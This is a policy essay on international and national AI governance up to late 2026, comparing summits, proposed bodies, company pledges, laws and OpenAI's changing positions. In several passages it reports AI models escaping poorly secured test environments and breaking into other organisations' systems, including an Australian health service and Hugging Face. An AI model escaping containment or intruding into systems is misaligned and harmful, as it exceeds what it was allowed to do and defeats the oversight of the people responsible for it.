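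Safeguards are a weaker nuclear precedent for this than the convention governments quickly agreed on after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The trigger for notification is fairly clear, and radiation detectors in neighbouring countries will often reveal an accident that a state doesn't report. An AI incident may leave no trace that other countries can detect, and the government concerned may not know about it unless the company reports it.

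Donald Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

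This is broader than the statement Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise will work. It would also be extremely hard to verify. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a machine had recommended. The promise also limits how armed forces use AI, while the founders' plan was about which systems anyone may build.

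The Shenzhen trip also bears on Altman's hope that American control over chips could bring other countries into a common system. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent thought the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Washington was using chips to protect its lead and was not offering access in return for accepting inspections. China might not value such an offer much anyway, since Bessent said it was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence. He said it wanted to build its own, although he thought it was many years behind.

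### Two proposals from late 2026

In October 2026, 420 scientists proposed a new body with a much narrower job than the one OpenAI had described. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) responds to cases in which models escaped from poorly secured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories, including Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, want anyone who develops, tests or deploys models capable of hacking to keep those models offline by default.

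They accept that this can't work for every model, because many are useful only when connected. So they ask for an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, that would standardise the best ways to contain and align models with more access to the outside world. Organisations would have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

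The case for compulsory reports is strong. One of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, and the Australian prime minister disclosed it only in September. The US-China channel would not help in such a case, since Australia isn't part of it. The proposed body would hold something like the fifth power, over security, though its role in the letter is to standardise good practice, with no mention of penalties. It would need neither a compute threshold nor a definition of superintelligence, which makes it much easier to set up than the agency OpenAI proposed. Its weakness is that a company might not notice a failure, or might hide it, and the letter provides for no inspectors to check.

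The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has the more ambitious plan. At the UN in September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, which Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* saw as putting him on a collision course with Trump. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and a setting, the G20 group of major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

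1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said the matter was urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human direction. OpenAI's founders had a similar danger in mind, and the third guardrail resembles their call for audits. AISI is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

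As of early December, the compact was a British proposal that no other government had to accept. Burnham proposed no agency to carry it out, and he asked the AI companies to cooperate without announcing any way to make them. The G20, which includes both the United States and China, normally works by consensus, and Stan reports that Washington had already asked the group to stay out of governing AI. The most Britain can realistically hope for in 2027 may be a text like Bletchley's, with a few standards that governments could later write into their own laws.

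The table compares each body or proposal with the five powers in OpenAI's post.

| Body or proposal | Inspect systems | Require audits | Test against safety standards | Restrict deployment | Set security levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Network | No | No | Joint tests and shared methods, all voluntary | No | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | No | No | No |
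| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No, but states must have risks assessed | No | States must consider banning some uses | No |
| China's cooperation organisation (2025 proposal) | No | No | No | No | No |
| US-China dialogue and channel | No | No | No | A spoken promise on military use only | No |
| Scientists' containment body (proposed) | No | No | No | No | Would standardise good practice |
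| Manchester Compact (proposed) | No | Independent checks, with no enforcer named | Draft standards due in December 2026 | No | A general aim only |

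## Company commitments, national laws and OpenAI's later positions

Since 2023, companies have acted first and countries second, roughly the order OpenAI's founders expected. By December 2026 the companies had made several rounds of promises, and the European Union and three American states had laws on frontier AI. The EU can now examine a model and take it off the market, which none of the international bodies can do.

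### What the companies promised

In July 2023, two months after the founders' post, OpenAI and six other companies agreed to a set of safeguards with President Biden's White House. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous behaviour. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

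The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also has an odd threshold, because its promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the best model the same company already had. Two companies could therefore build equally capable models, and only the one that had been behind would have promised to test its model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they too saw them as a first stage.

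Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, each agreeing to define a level of risk it considers intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below that level. This restricts deployment, the fourth power on OpenAI's list, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has crossed it. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that developers have since backslid on their safety commitments.

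Testing agreements have given outsiders more direct access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute that later became CAISI test their major models before and after release. The British institute, AISI, has similar arrangements. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the two institutes' work with concrete improvements to its systems. These agreements are the nearest thing to inspection that the companies have accepted voluntarily, but they do not let either institute stop a release.

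The American government has stopped releases anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Washington had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The United States therefore exercises the fourth power, but developers cannot know in advance what would make a model fail. An international agency could hardly work like this, because other countries would suspect that the hidden criteria favoured American companies.

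On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

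The administration's AI task force set the first deadlines in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The auditors may therefore be in place before the standards they need are settled.

Companies also keep signing new principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed in December to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which followed a meeting with King Charles III.

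### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a permanent organisation, a plan OpenAI confirmed in September in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Li Jia writes on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should keep their earlier promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources.

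The companies are modelling their planned standards authority on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They first wanted federal oversight too, but that idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies went ahead without federal oversight and have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

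This leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI company that disliked the new authority's standards could presumably stay out. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

### What the laws allow

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall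 the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission therefore has most of the five powers, but only within the EU market. A company can avoid a European recall by not selling in the EU, though it would lose many customers. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. That could be a serious gap, since a superintelligence might be dangerous while its developer was still training it or using it only in-house.

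California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires outside audits or lets the state block a release.

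Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern but adds annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require them.

| Law | Compute threshold | Inspect systems | Require audits | Test against safety standards | Restrict deployment | Set security levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No annual audit, but the Commission can appoint outside experts | Yes | Yes | Requires adequate protection |
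| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No | Companies follow their own published frameworks | No | Companies set their own |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No | No | Companies follow their own published frameworks | No | Companies set their own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Companies follow their own published frameworks | No | Companies set their own |

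Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December, but Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before models are released, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This closely resembles the yearly limit in OpenAI's 2023 post, but with a national regulator instead of an international one. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing.

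### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI was already resisting some regulation when Altman called for more. On 24 May 2023, two days after the post, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. On 26 May he said it had no plans to leave. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the draft act. The company had argued in 2022 that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although it could have high-risk uses.

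That fits the founders' view that the models of the time did not need an agency, but it also resembles the case IBM's Montgomery made for regulating only the uses of AI. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill than the later SB 53, arguing that such rules should be federal, and the governor vetoed the bill.

The clearest reversal came at another Senate hearing in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style process of prior approval for AI would be, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, but two years earlier Altman had recommended to the Senate that companies be required to get a licence before releasing a model, which is a form of prior approval.

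Altman raised the idea of an international agency again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Agence France-Presse, he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI and respond quickly as circumstances changed.

OpenAI gave its most detailed plan for the United States in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, and large developers would need a yearly independent audit. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted the proposed federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

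The plan would make two of the five powers, audits and testing, compulsory in the United States, but let the company decide whether to release a model. If a report found the model dangerous, the company could publish the findings with its response and still release it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique, contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its assessment.

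On 1 July Altman proposed an international counterpart in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him describing a forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios called this "an IAEA for AI". Like the IAEA, but unlike the agency in the 2023 post, it would help its members use the technology. But a forum led by the United States would be much harder for China to join.

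OpenAI's language became more urgent in September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules and governments for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that the company had previously declined to back some of them. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER bill. A revised version of FRONTIER is the third of the bills that would let the government block models, but it is unclear whether OpenAI supports that version.

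The international proposal that OpenAI published on 21 September asked for less than the company had sought in the US in June, when it wanted evaluation before release to be compulsory. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led effort, built on the institutes in the Network, to agree on ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, keep humans in charge of automated research and classify incidents. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

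Altman briefed the UN Security Council two days later. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Under such a rule, someone would have to judge that case before training began, which is earlier than any licence for release. But the measures he asked for were common standards, quick incident reports and secure channels between governments and experts. He also wanted countries to be able to verify compliance. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

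In October he reportedly told OpenAI's staff that he still favoured the agency. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and Long Yue, also of Wallstreetcn, gives a full account in Chinese. Altman described three proposals that the industry had discussed:

1. An international body like the IAEA would enforce safety standards. Altman leaned towards this one.
2. The leading laboratories would merge or pool their output in something like CERN, and supply new models to the countries taking part. He called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis.
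3. The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman said the last option was obviously terrible and that he included it only for completeness. He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for, but that it could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. The account comes from unnamed people who knew about the meeting, and it does not make clear whether his preferred body could refuse a release.

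On 30 November Altman and Brockman returned to the 2023 post's idea of limiting AI capability. They proposed that laboratories agree on a series of thresholds, and that no laboratory pass a threshold without showing that its safeguards are good enough (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

This time they suggested a measure, called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words it is

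perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice models work with fragments of words.) If a model gives each correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model scores lower, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

A developer can calculate the measure early, without designing a test for every dangerous ability. But the score depends on the chosen text, so the laboratories would have to use the same passages and keep them out of training. It would also miss some gains from later training or better tools, which may not improve how well a model predicts ordinary text.

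The bigger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Their 2026 proposal included a measure, which their 2023 proposal had lacked, but it no longer included an enforcer.

### Whether the calls served OpenAI

One criticism is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit its largest companies. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups do not. Long reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang make the same objection. Both have commercial interests too, since Meta competes with OpenAI and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry.

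OpenAI's main reply is that small developers would be exempt. The founders wrote in 2023 that regulators should not apply similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Lehane wanted the 2026 rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". The exemption should reassure a company that builds small products on other people's models, but less so one that hopes to overtake OpenAI, because the rules would start to apply to it just as it became a serious rival.

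The exemption may also shrink over time. If the threshold depends on capability, as Altman has preferred since 2023, falling costs will bring more developers over it each year. The exemption does not determine who writes the rules. Li reports a fear that the planned standards authority could make it hard for competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set standards. ARI accepts that regulators need the laboratories' expertise, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

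The other charge is that the proposal delays regulation. A company can look responsible by calling for a global agency to control future superintelligence while it fights rules that would bind it now, and the agency may never exist. OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act, its opposition to SB 1047 and Altman's answer to Cruz all support this charge.

The renewed calls of 2026 are some evidence against the view that Altman only wanted to look cooperative while regulation seemed likely, because that motive would have given him little reason to bring up the IAEA again under an administration that rejects global governance. But the administration's opposition also meant that the call carried little risk for OpenAI, since Washington was unlikely to act on it. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's support for compulsory audits, which states can and do require by law, and from its statement that it paused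 the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

Wanting an international agency is consistent with opposing licences now. A national licence slows companies in only one country and gives their foreign rivals time to catch up, whereas an international rule would slow everyone. A new regulator may also be too inexperienced to judge a frontier model, and OpenAI's June plan asks for CAISI to build expertise first. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted licences only for much more powerful systems, so he could favour licences in principle and still think it was too early to require them.

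That last defence has become weaker, because it is harder to argue that the power to stop dangerous systems can wait if those systems are close. In September 2026 Lehane justified OpenAI's new positions by citing the recent jump in capabilities, and in November Altman and Brockman described the industry as approaching superintelligence.

The argument about foreign rivals also cannot explain why the proposal of 21 September ruled out licences in an international agreement, where they would do the least harm to American companies in particular. Under the 2023 plan, countries would act before the agency did, but OpenAI's June blueprint would deny CAISI the power to restrict deployment. An international agency therefore could not learn from an American regulator's use of that power.
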